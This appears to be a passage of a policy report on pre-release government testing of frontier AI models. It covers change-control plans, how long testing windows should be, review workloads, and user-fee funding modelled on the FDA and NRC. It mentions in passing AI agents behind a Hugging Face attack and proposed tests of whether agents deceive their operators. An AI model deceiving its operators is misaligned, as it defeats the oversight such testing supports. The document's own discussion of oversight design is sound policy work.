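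The FDA lets makers of devices that use AI seek advance authorization for planned changes through a predetermined change control plan. It finalized guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* explains that the company describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their effects. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application. Changes that stay within the plan need no new 510(k) or premarket approval supplement, according to MedPath's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

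A company that sells software for reading chest X-rays could, for instance, plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would set the accuracy each new version must reach on a fixed set of images. If the company wanted the software to read brain scans, it would have to go back to the FDA.

### Sorting changes to a frontier model

A similar plan for a frontier model would have to be narrower, because a change to a general-purpose model can affect more than the skill it targets. More training on programming, for example, might also make the model better at hacking, while a device that reads chest X-rays can be tested on its accuracy at that one task. The table applies the device approach to three common changes.

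| Change | Could go ahead under an agreed plan if | Would need another review if |
|---|---|---|
| New safety classifier | The old safeguards stay in place and the new one passes agreed attacks | It replaces an old safeguard, or the developer relaxes the model's refusals at the same time |
| New tool | It offers the same kind of access as an existing tool, such as a second calculator | It lets the model run code, control other systems or contact other agents |
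| New round of training | It uses the planned data and method, and agreed tests show no important gain in dangerous skills | It goes beyond the plan, or the tests show such a gain |

Testers would not need to repeat every test when the clock restarts. To check a replacement classifier, they could attack the safeguards again without remeasuring the model's knowledge of biology. A big new round of training would probably require both kinds of test, since it can change what the model knows and how readily it refuses.

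Current proposals classify these changes differently. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change to a model's deployment that calls for a new risk assessment. Its examples are adding a feature, giving customers a new way to fine-tune the model, and releasing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A new tool could qualify, but another round of training with no visible change in features might not, unless officials treated the result as a new model. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write more precise criteria.

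Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should update their model reports after material changes in capability. Its examples include extra tools and more inference compute, the computing a model uses while it answers. More inference compute can make a model more capable without any change to its weights. OpenAI found that the agents behind most of the Hugging Face attack were using extremely high reasoning effort.

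Under the European code, developers decide whether a change is material. Kwon and Casper warn that small changes can add up without any single one triggering a new assessment. Suppose a rule requires another review when a model's score on a hacking test rises by five percentage points. If the developer compared each version with the one before, five updates of three points each would raise the score by 15 points with no review. Comparing each version with the last one that outsiders reviewed would trigger the rule at the second update.

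### What a complete submission would contain

A developer could start a 30-day review clock by submitting an early checkpoint and a two-page summary, then wait until day 27 to submit the version it plans to release. An acceptance review like the FDA's could prevent this if developers knew in advance what the submission had to contain.

The most important item would be the model itself, in the version the developer intends to release. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files, would let an inspector with access to those files confirm later that nobody had altered them. Testers would need the complete product, a version with reduced safeguards, the tools customers will get, and a usage allowance large enough for long experiments. According to PolicyRisk, Warner's bill would require weights and details of how the model runs. That is more than testers get if they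 can only send requests to the developer's servers.

The file should also include the developer's own test results, with enough detail about prompts, tools and failed attempts for someone else to repeat the tests. It should list the safeguards, any changes planned before launch, and how the developer already uses the model internally, including any incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders need deep but secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety claims, so published documents alone wouldn't be enough. Much of the file would be commercially sensitive, and testers might have to read the most sensitive parts at the developer's offices.

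An acceptance review could take about three working days. Officials would confirm that the model runs, that its version matches the paperwork and that the file includes the required results. If a file that arrived on 1 June passed, the 30 days would count from that date and end on 1 July. If the release version was missing until 10 June, the 30 days would start then and end on 10 July, so the developer would gain nothing by sending an incomplete file early. The acceptance review would need its own time limit and a published list of what the file must contain. Otherwise, officials could delay the clock whenever they were busy by asking for more documents.

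A file can pass this check and still be poor. On day 12, testers might discover that the developer left out its most worrying results, or a new round of training might replace the model they had been testing. They would then need extra days, as the FDA gets after a major amendment. If the developer can launch regardless, testers could at least publicly report what they didn't receive. The U.S. House bill would require the outside organisations licensed under it to describe in their reports any material limit on their access.

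## How long the testing window should be

The best-known government testing window is the 30 days in Executive Order 14409, though an earlier draft had 90. Senators have since proposed 21 and 45 days. In public, people have argued for these numbers mostly on grounds other than how long the tests take.

### Where the numbers came from

LaCasse reports in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that President Trump planned to sign the 90-day version on 21 May 2026 but rejected it after speaking with David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The order he signed on 2 June was nearly the same, with 30 days instead of 90. Officials had reportedly split into three camps. Sacks favoured light regulation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter limits on models that foreign adversaries could use as weapons, and a group around Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted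 companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models.

The AI industry reportedly preferred 14 days, so 30 looks like a political compromise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right". Some critics worried more about the power early access gives officials than about the number of days. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their say over who gets a model first against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A longer window would give officials more time to apply that pressure.

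The 45 days come from the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a bill by Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

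On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, blocked it. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also wanted federal standards to address the patchwork of state laws, and he described AI as a race with China. None of these objections was about the number 45, and the sponsors didn't defend it either, at least in the remarks that Roll Call reported. Schatz argued that companies heading for enormous stock-market listings would not restrain themselves voluntarily. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how long a window the Senate would accept.

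Ten weeks earlier, Warner had proposed 21 days. In a speech prepared for that bill's introduction, he argued that the worst national security failures often come from recognising a threat but acting only after a crisis, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). That argument supports testing before release, but it doesn't favour 21 days over 14 or 45. Recent safety incidents, which Kim cited in support of the September bill, may explain part of the increase.

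The July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would also require the NSA to set up a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure and their software suppliers could try a model against their own systems before release. If a power company had to wait for the NSA's testers to finish, neither would get the full 21 days.

Another common figure, 20 business days (28 calendar days if there are no public holidays), comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives it as an example of reasonable effort and doesn't require developers to hold a model back for that long. Anyone who borrows the number should also check whether it covers testing itself, because a public call for qualified evaluators could stay open for 20 business days before anyone outside the developer had access to the model.

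China's internet regulator has 30 working days to register a complete filing under 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, which the country's 2023 measures extend to many public generative AI services. The provider may file up to ten working days after its service starts, so this limit doesn't give testers any time before launch. The 2023 measures also call for a security assessment but set no time limit for it.

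As of December 2026, the only American figure in force was the executive order's maximum of 30 days. If Warner's bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, he would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the form of their AI legislation is unclear, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Divided government also makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

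### Building the window from the work

A better way to choose a length is to add up the time each step of a review takes. Testers first connect the model to their systems and check that it works. They then go through several rounds of elicitation, each depending on what they learned from the last. Once they have a good set-up, they run the main tests, and people study the results. The developer then fixes the problems found, and the testers test the fixes.

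More computers can shorten the main tests, and more analysts can shorten the analysis. The other steps mostly have to happen in sequence. A rough formula is:

Calendar days = 7/5 × (S + kE + max(L, M/c) + A/n + F + R)

Here S is the number of days for set-up, k the number of elicitation rounds and E the number of days each round takes. M is the total machine time for the main tests, and c is the number of tests that can run at once. L is the length of the longest single test, which is the minimum time for the main tests however many machines there are. A is the person-days of analysis, n the number of analysts, F the number of days for the developer's fix and R the number of days for the retest. The fraction 7/5 converts working days to calendar days, which slightly overstates the total because computers can run over the weekend.

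The inputs in this example are invented, though none seems extravagant. Suppose set-up takes three working days and testers need three rounds of elicitation, each lasting three days. The main tests consist of 600 attempts that average half a day, or 300 machine-days in total. With 100 attempts running at once, the tests take three days, and the longest single attempt takes two. Eight analysts share 40 person-days of work and finish in five days. The developer needs five days to make the fix, and the testers need three to retest.

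The total is 3 + 9 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 3 = 28 working days, or about 39 calendar days. With twice the computing power and twice as many analysts, it would fall to 24.5 working days, or about 34 calendar days. Even with unlimited computing power and analysts, it would be 22 working days, or about 31 calendar days, so on these assumptions more money could not fit the whole cycle into 30 calendar days.

Rearranging the work would shorten the review more than doubling the resources would. Testers could report a broken safeguard as soon as they found it, so the developer could fix it while the main tests and analysis continued. If the whole fix overlapped with those steps, the review would take 23 working days, or about 32 calendar days. Testers who already had a working connection to the developer's systems might also save a day or two of set-up. Both changes require the developer to cooperate throughout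 the review.

The length needed depends heavily on whether the window includes the fix. In the original example, a 30-day window would give testers time to finish their analysis and tell the developer what was wrong, but would leave only about a day for the fix. Thirty days may be enough to inform the government, but it is too short to give the public a repaired and retested model unless the clock stops during the repair or the steps overlap.

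### What more days of testing can reveal

The formula does not determine how many attempts or elicitation rounds are enough. If a model fails all n independent attempts in the same set-up, the highest success rate compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That upper limit is about 45 percent after five failures, 6 percent after 50, and 1 percent after 300.

Testers with enough computers can run those 300 attempts in parallel, so this kind of certainty requires more money than time. But the results apply only to the set-up the testers used. If the model lacked a tool that a real attacker would have, the test could miss a serious danger however often they repeated it. Discovering that danger would take another round of elicitation.

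Elicitation matters more on long tasks. A full attack on one of UK AISI's practice networks takes 32 steps. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of completing each step and can't retry a failed one. It would complete the attack about 3 percent of the time. If better tools raised its chance at each step to 97 percent, it would succeed about 38 percent of the time. Real models can often retry, so the true effect would probably be smaller. But a modest improvement in the testers' set-up could still reveal that an apparently weak model is dangerous, which is a good reason to protect the time for elicitation when the window is short.

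There is little direct evidence on how long testers need. METR expected that more elicitation would have raised its o3 scores. The best available argument for a 90-day window is a report that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months, since a 45-day window would have closed before then. But the report is one anonymous tester's account of a 2023 model, and testers now have better tools and more practice.

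### Whether stronger models need longer tests

METR reports that its current tasks can't reliably measure models that succeed at work that would take a skilled person more than 16 hours. A model may finish such work much sooner. If a task would take a person 160 hours and a model works five times as fast, each attempt would take 32 hours, and testers could run many at once. Stronger models would lengthen the test runs by days rather than months.

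Making the tests is the harder problem. A task that takes a person a month is slow to design, and METR-style measurements also need skilled people to attempt it to establish how long it takes. Testers who began this work on the day they received a model would probably not finish within 90 days. Preparing the tasks beforehand would be much better than lengthening the window, because testers might then need only a few days to run them.

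Analysis will probably take longer as models do more on their own. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days analysing one week of agents' behaviour, and they already knew that something had gone wrong. Testers looking for an unknown problem in thousands of pages of model activity have a harder job. Other AI models can help read the records, but someone has to check that those models don't miss the same things every time.

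Some testing gets easier as models improve. If a model completes an old test on the first try, testers can stop repeating it and move on to a harder one. Stronger models therefore don't necessarily need proportionally longer windows, but a window that was long enough in 2024 may not be long enough now. A law could let officials revise the length every year or two, as long as they published their reasons.

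### Seven weeks at the top

Testing takes up more of a model's useful life when models go out of date quickly. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). He was arguing for binding law, but opponents of a long window can use the same fact to argue that a model might be obsolete before testing ends.

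Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that the leading model on its index stays on top for a median of about seven weeks. A 14-day testing window is about 29 percent of that time, a 30-day window 61 percent and a 45-day window 92 percent. A 90-day window would be nearly twice as long as the median lead.

New drugs stay valuable for much longer. If a drug sells for 12 years before cheaper copies arrive, a standard review of about a year, including the filing period, takes up roughly 8 percent of that time. The same share of seven weeks would be four days. By this measure, even the industry's preferred window for AI is much more burdensome than a drug review.

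But the comparison exaggerates the cost in two ways. A model can keep earning money after a rival overtakes it on an index, and a delay that applies to everyone doesn't shorten anyone's lead. Suppose company A would release the best model on 1 March and company B would overtake it on 19 April, 49 days later. If both had to wait 45 days, the releases would move to 15 April and 3 June, and A would still lead for 49 days. If the rule covered only A, A's lead would shrink to four days.

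Companies should worry most about an uneven rule. A testing window that applied only to closed American models would help foreign developers and those that release open models. If it applied to everyone, it would mainly delay the benefits to users by a few weeks. That delay matters, especially if the model is useful in medicine or in defending computer networks, but it is less serious than losing nearly a whole product cycle, which is how the percentages make it look.

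### How many reviews are open at once

The length of the window also affects how many models testers must handle at once. Under Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of reviews in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each review takes. If five developers each release a model every two months, 2.5 models arrive per month. Testers would then have an average of 2.5 reviews in progress with a 30-day window and 7.5 with a 90-day window.

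For each proposal, the table applies the same release rate and shows how much of the 28-working-day example would be completed with the original staff and no overlapping steps.

| Window | How far the example review would get | Share of seven weeks | Average reviews in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (reported industry preference) | First day of the third elicitation round | 29% | 1.2 |
| 21 days (Senate bill, July 2026) | Main tests finished, no analysis | 43% | 1.75 |
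| 20 business days (European figure) | Analysis finished, no fix | 57% | 2.3 |
| 30 days (Executive Order 14409) | First day or so of the fix | 61% | 2.5 |
| 45 days (Senate bill, September 2026) | Retest finished, about four working days left | 92% | 3.75 |
| 90 days (abandoned draft order) | Time for two full cycles | 184% | 7.5 |

Lengthening the window from 30 days to 90 triples the number of reviews open at once, but not the number of people needed. In the example, each model requires 40 person-days of analysis, so 2.5 models a month require 100 person-days a month with either window. About five analysts could do that if the work arrived evenly. But developers often release models close together, and a longer window would let testers spread the work from busy weeks over more time.

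A longer window can't make up for a permanent shortage of testers. If testers could finish two reviews a month but developers submitted 2.5 models, the backlog would grow by half a review each month, or six a year. Extending the window from 30 days to 90 would delay missed deadlines by a few months, but the backlog would keep growing.

More open reviews also mean that testers hold more unreleased models that could be stolen. With a 90-day window and a release every two months, each developer would submit its next model a month before testers finished with the last one. Developers might respond by releasing less often. If all five moved to one release every three months, the average number of open reviews would fall from 7.5 to five. But each release might then be a bigger jump in capability and need more testing.

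### Delay, rivals and defenders

A long window would delay sales and public use more than research, because a developer waiting to release a model can still use it internally and train the next one, unless the rules restrict that too. This weakens the usual security argument against a long window, which is that China would catch up while American companies waited. The delay could still help China catch up if Chinese companies won customers in the meantime, or if lost revenue reduced what American companies could spend on their next models.

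Delay can also hurt people who defend computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware. Banks and power companies that get such a model early can repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. The executive order puts the government's access before the release to trusted partners, so a full 90-day window would have kept these defenders waiting. This delay is a better argument against the abandoned draft than a few weeks of lost sales.

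But defenders also need time between the partner release and the public one to fix what they find. Suppose a developer has 45 days before it makes a model public. If the government has the model alone for 30 days, partners get 15. If the government starts on day 1 and partners start on day 11, once early tests have found no reason to withhold the model from them, partners get 35 days and the government still gets all 45. The second plan would make the same total delay much more useful, but it gives more people access to the model earlier, so partners would need good security of their own.

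A failure found by attackers can do more damage than a month of delay, but neither side has good figures for comparing the two. A window of about a month and a half seems defensible for an unfamiliar and potentially dangerous model, but is much harder to defend for every small update.

### One length, several lengths or an extension

A fixed window is easy to understand, and a company can plan around 45 days more easily than around the possibility that an official will call. Five Democratic senators argued for predictability in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), which is described in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They wrote that clear standards would preserve the incentive to build and use trusted American models while letting the government act quickly on real risks. The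 senators were asking about restrictions on models in general, but their argument also applies to a testing window.

The weakness of a fixed window is that it gives a small update as many days as a completely new model. The FDA reviews priority drugs faster than standard ones, but it chooses them for their expected benefits. A review system for AI would probably give the shorter window to less dangerous models instead. A useful model can also be dangerous, so the FDA's reason for faster review doesn't fully apply to AI.

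Suppose that, of the 2.5 models arriving each month, one is new and the other 1.5 are updates. If every model got 45 days, testers would have an average of 3.75 reviews under way at once. If new models got 45 days and updates got 14, the average would be 1.5 + 0.7 = 2.2. That is fewer than the 2.5 under a fixed 30-day window, even though new models would get 50% more time.

A tiered system needs a rule for sorting models. The House's FRONTIER Act sorts developers by revenue and AI spending. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), the "large" tier covers developers with gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the previous 36 months. The "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These thresholds are fairly easy to check, and they put the heavier duties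 on companies that can afford them. But they would be a bad way to set a testing window, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

Early test results would be a better basis for deciding which models need longer testing. Every covered model could get 14 days, with another 31 if it crossed a threshold for dangerous skills or scored well above the last version that outsiders had reviewed. The testers would have to decide whether a model got the extra time, or at least check the decision, since a developer would have a strong incentive to describe a new model as an update. The example suggests that testers would still be in the middle of elicitation after 14 days, so the threshold would have to be low enough to catch a model that looked only fairly dangerous at that stage.

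Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed "continuous" testing instead, with heightened review for systems that show dangerous capabilities. Her framework doesn't yet have legislative text, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). An aide suggested that people with national security expertise could test whether systems can help with weapons, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators. Continuous testing would spread the work over a model's development and could shorten the final review but not replace it, because someone still has to test the version the public will get.

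Other bills set a condition instead of a number of days. A bipartisan Senate bill from 2025 would bar developers from deploying advanced systems until they met criteria set by a new federal programme, according to PYMNTS. A 2026 bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require federal approval before any advanced model reached the public, as Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports. A condition is better than any fixed window at keeping a model from the public until its review is finished. But without a time limit, a slow or understaffed agency could hold a safe model back for a year.

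An extendable window falls between a fixed period and an open-ended condition. Testers could get, for example, one 15-day extension if they found a serious problem, or if the developer changed the model or delivered something important late. If a quarter of the new models in the tiered example needed the extension, the average number of reviews under way at once would rise only from 2.2 to about 2.3. Keeping extensions from becoming routine is harder, but it would help to require a published reason and a supervisor's signature and to limit each review to one extension.

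These examples are too rough to prove that 45 days is right, but they suggest that 14 days is too short for a first serious look at a new frontier model and that 90 is hard to justify for most models. Another elicitation round would use up almost all the spare time in a 45-day window. To avoid a last-minute rush, testers might aim to finish their main experiments by day 21, which would leave 24 days to analyse the results, repair the model and test it again.

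## Who pays the reviewers

A 45-day window is of little use to testers who lack the staff and computers to do the tests. Drug companies pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews, and the nuclear industry pays for nearly all of the NRC's work. Governments pay for the main public testers of frontier AI, and developers give those testers free access to their models.

### Fees in return for time goals

In the early 1990s, the FDA had a backlog of overdue drug applications and too few people to clear it. In 1992, Congress passed PDUFA, which let the agency charge drug companies and spend the money on more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to specific performance goals, as FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* recounts. Congress has to renew the deal every five years. According to American Action Forum's *Primer*, this schedule gives the agency enough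 time to plan its hiring while still allowing the goals to be adjusted as the science and workload change.

A company that applies for approval of a new drug in fiscal year 2027 pays $4,600,753 if the application needs clinical data, and half that if it doesn't. It pays on submission. If the FDA refuses to file the application, or the company withdraws it before filing, the agency refunds 75 percent, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. An incomplete file can therefore cost a company about $1.15 million and delay its application. A company that resubmits an application after a rejection doesn't pay again.

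Companies also pay an annual programme fee for many of the drugs they already sell. The 2027 fee is $416,857 for each strength of a product, with at most five fees per approved application. The FDA aims to raise 80 percent of its fee income this way and 20 percent from applications, so fees on existing products fund most of the review of new ones.

FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* reports that the agency spent $1.76 billion on drug review that year, which supported the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. User fees covered 77 percent of the spending, up from 74 percent in 2021.

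### How far taxpayers' money could fall

Congress might be tempted to let the fees replace taxpayers' money. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) says the statute forbids this, but the protection is weaker than a ban. The law sets two minimums, one for the FDA's overall appropriation for salaries and expenses and one for what the agency spends from appropriations on drug review. Both are based on 1997 levels and adjusted for inflation. If either amount falls below its minimum, the FDA can't collect and spend the fees. Congress must also specify the fee amounts in each year's appropriations law.

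In fiscal year 2025, the FDA spent $399 million of taxpayers' money on drug review. That spending could have fallen by 28 percent, to the required minimum of $288 million, without putting the fees at risk. The overall appropriation could have fallen by more than half. Still, Citeline's *Congress Already Preparing For User Fee Bills* mentions a concern among FDA employees that, under a House funding proposal for 2026, the agency might have to cut non-review work to meet the spending conditions attached to its fees.

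### Device fees and small companies

Device companies pay much less per application than drug companies. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports that device fees rose by 10 percent for 2027, while the drug application fee fell by 1.7 percent.

| Application, fiscal year 2027 | Standard fee | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| New drug, clinical data required | $4,600,753 | Can request a waiver for its first application |
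| New drug, no clinical data required | $2,300,376 | Can request a waiver for its first application |
| Device, premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| Device, De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Device, 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |

A small device company pays a quarter of the standard fee on each of the three main routes. A small drug company can avoid the fee on its first application, and drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt. In fiscal year 2025, companies paid the fee for 68 drug applications and paid no fee for about 51, with the FDA counting an application without clinical data as half an application. The companies that pay make up the difference through higher fees.

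### The renewal due in 2027

The current fee agreement expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA needs new legislation to keep collecting fees after that, according to FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. The agency published a proposed goals letter for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026 and must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. The proposal would cut base revenue by a net $48.3 million, mostly because of administrative savings, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). It would also limit the small-business waiver to companies based in the United States.

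The president signed the last renewal on 30 September 2022, the day the old deal expired. The FDA then pleaded with companies to pay their programme fees as soon as possible, and by 10 November it had collected most of them, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*. At the end of fiscal year 2025, the agency had enough fee money in reserve to run the programme for about 11.5 weeks. A lapse longer than that could leave it unable to pay many of its reviewers, which puts pressure on everyone to accept whatever the FDA and the industry have agreed.

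### Paying the NRC by the hour

The NRC charges applicants for the hours its staff spend on their files, at roughly $320 an hour in fiscal year 2025. A review that took 20,000 hours would cost $6.4 million at that rate, and another 500 hours of questions would add $160,000.

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act requires the NRC to recover about 100 percent of its budget from the industry, apart from the cost of activities that Congress excludes, such as developing rules for advanced reactors. The hourly charges provide part of that money, and most of the rest comes from annual fees on licence holders, roughly $5 million for each operating power reactor.

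Under the ADVANCE Act, companies applying to build advanced reactors have paid a reduced hourly rate of about $150 since October 2025. The rate covers the salaries and benefits of the staff who work directly on reviews but leaves out most overhead. It would cut the bill for the 20,000-hour review from $6.4 million to $3 million. The discount makes sense if Congress wants new designs, but applicants no longer pay the full cost of their own reviews.

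Hourly billing encourages applicants to submit complete files, but gives the agency no financial reason to finish quickly. Under a flat fee, the agency absorbs the cost of a slow review, and the fee caps in Executive Order 14300 would move the NRC partway towards that system. A flat fee seems better for AI testing, because testers who are puzzled by a result may need another round of elicitation, and they shouldn't have to justify a bigger bill to the developer first.

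### Does the money bend decisions?

Critics of user fees worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The FDA's fees seem to reward approval, because approval brings the agency a programme fee every year, on top of the application fee it collects even for rejected drugs. For a drug sold in a single strength for 12 years, programme fees would total about $5 million at the 2027 rate, more than the application fee.

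The FDA uses a formula in the statute to calculate the total it aims to collect in fees each year, then sets the fees to reach that total. Another approval therefore mostly lowers the fee per product. Companies owe the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The agency pools the fees, which it describes as "not a fee for service", so a reviewer's salary doesn't depend on approving a particular drug.

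Companies don't always get what they want. About a third of the standard applications from fiscal year 2024 had not won approval in the first review cycle, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the FDA turns down too many applications that it could eventually approve. This is decent evidence against the crudest version of the capture objection, but weaker evidence about close cases, where a small bias would be hard to detect. The finding that the amount of funding mattered much more than its source doesn't help much here, because it concerns how fast the FDA worked, not how carefully.

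Comparing applications that paid the fee with those that were exempt wouldn't reliably show whether fees bias reviewers. The exempt applications are mostly for rare diseases or from small companies, and the FDA might treat them differently for good medical reasons. The comparison would also miss a bias in favour of the whole industry, the kind pooled fees would be most likely to produce.

The negotiated goals are a more plausible route for industry influence. Holland & Knight (2026) describes them as a way to ensure that the FDA uses the fees to reduce review time and regulate more transparently. Speed is a legitimate aim, but the companies that pay the fees also help decide how fast a review the agency should promise. Settling the latest letter took 127 negotiating sessions, according to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*. Approvals bunch near FDA deadlines, which shows that such promises change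 how the agency works, but the evidence that they make drugs less safe is only suggestive.

The new letter shows how hard this influence is to judge. The FDA would hire an outside body to assess first-cycle reviews and recommend ways to reduce missed goal dates, clock extensions and "complete responses", the letters that turn down an application in its present form. Fewer complete responses could mean that companies had submitted better files, or that reviewers had let more weaknesses pass. The first explanation is at least credible, because the new letter also adds meetings about factory problems three to six months before an application, which would help companies submit better files.

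The industry also showed its bargaining power in the talks about where companies test drugs. The FDA wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that ran their first human trials abroad, but the negotiations moved towards a $2 million fee cut for those that ran them in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The August proposal would halve the application fee if at least one qualifying early trial took place in the United States. This was a real concession, but it did not concern the standard of evidence for approval.

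The FDA consults patient groups, publishes the draft and takes public comments, and Congress has the final say. Defenders of the system can fairly cite these steps against the charge of secrecy. The steps are a less convincing answer on bargaining power, because Congress receives a finished package about eight months before the fees expire, and rejecting it would put about three-quarters of the drug review budget at risk.

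An AI testing system could copy the fees without the negotiation. Congress could fix the testing window in law, or let the testing body set it after public consultation, and charge developers either way. Developers could still argue for a shorter window, but the testers' salaries wouldn't depend on reaching an agreement with them.

### Who pays for AI testing now

British taxpayers fund UK AISI's budget of £66 million a year. Much less is public about CAISI's funding. For fiscal year 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. At $1.30 to the pound, the British budget is more than eight times as large, though the figures cover different years. The gap in testing capacity may be smaller than the gap in funding because CAISI can draw on experts elsewhere in the government.

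Besides early access, developers may provide computing credits, which let testers run a model many times without paying. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and credits. This policy prevents a developer from paying for a favourable report. But METR still needs the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model, and the size of the free allowance can limit how many attempts METR makes. Some commercial evaluators charge developers for similar work.

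Government funding can also lapse during a review. As of mid-November 2026, federal funding was due to expire on 11 December, although Congress was likely to pass a short extension, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In a shutdown, testers who relied entirely on appropriations might have to stop work while a developer's 30 days kept running. The FDA keeps a reserve of fee money partly for this reason. A testing body could do the same, or the law could pause the clock until the testers returned.

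### What a review might cost

At the release rate in the earlier example, testers would do 30 reviews a year. If each review occupied eight people for all 28 working days, the reviews would take 6,720 person-days a year, the work of about 31 full-time people. If testers spent half their time designing new tests, the body would need about 60 of them, plus perhaps 20 people for security, computer systems, legal work and management.

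| Illustrative annual budget | Cost |
|---|---|
| 80 staff at $350,000 each, including benefits and overhead | $28 million |
| Computing, at $400,000 per review | $12 million |
| Secure facilities and outside specialists | $5 million |
| Total | $45 million |
| Average for each of 30 reviews | $1.5 million |

The staff cost is close to the FDA's average total spending of about $341,000 per full-time position. The other inputs are guesses, and computing is the least certain. If computing cost $2 million per review, the average cost per review would rise to $3.1 million. If developers submitted only ten models and the staff stayed the same size, the average would be $3.7 million at the original computing cost. UK AISI's whole budget, spread over 30 reviews, would come to £2.2 million per review.

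All of these figures are below the $4.6 million drug application fee. But that fee is a poor guide to the cost of reviewing a drug, because application fees provide only about a fifth of the fee income. Dividing the whole drug review budget by the number of applications, including those exempt from the fee, gives nearly $15 million per application. This overstates the cost of a single review, since the budget also covers inspections, meetings, changes to existing drugs and safety monitoring.

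At $1.5 million per review, a developer with six releases a year would pay $9 million. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, so this would be less than 0.3 percent of annual AI spending for even the smallest developer in that tier. These developers could easily afford the testing, but collecting their money without giving them influence over the testers is harder.

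### Taxpayers, user fees or a levy

Taxpayer funding is the simplest way to keep developers' money out of testing. But it leaves the testers dependent on politicians, who may want a popular model released quickly or may lose interest in testing. A budget of $45 million is tiny by federal standards, so Congress could afford it but could also cut it without many people noticing.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money, and they already have secure facilities and technical staff. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. The centres would still depend on the Defense Department,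 which sponsors them and has its own interest in using powerful models.

User fees would grow with the number of models, but appropriations might not. Even so, more money doesn't guarantee more staff. The FDA's fee formula includes an adjustment for growing workloads, but by the end of fiscal year 2025 its drug centre had filled only one of the four reviewer positions created under that adjustment. A charge per review would also give developers another reason to describe a new model as a minor update. Small developers could get a discount like the one the FDA gives small device companies. At a quarter of the standard rate, they would pay $375,000.

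The bigger problem is that in a voluntary system like the one under Executive Order 14409, developers would pay a fee for volunteering. User fees make sense only if Congress first requires the testing.

An annual levy on large developers would weaken the incentive to avoid reviews, because a company would pay the same however many models it submitted. The FDA's programme fees show that this kind of income can also be steadier than application fees. In fiscal year 2024, application fees were 25 percent below the estimate and programme fees were 6 percent above it, which left the total 0.1 percent short.

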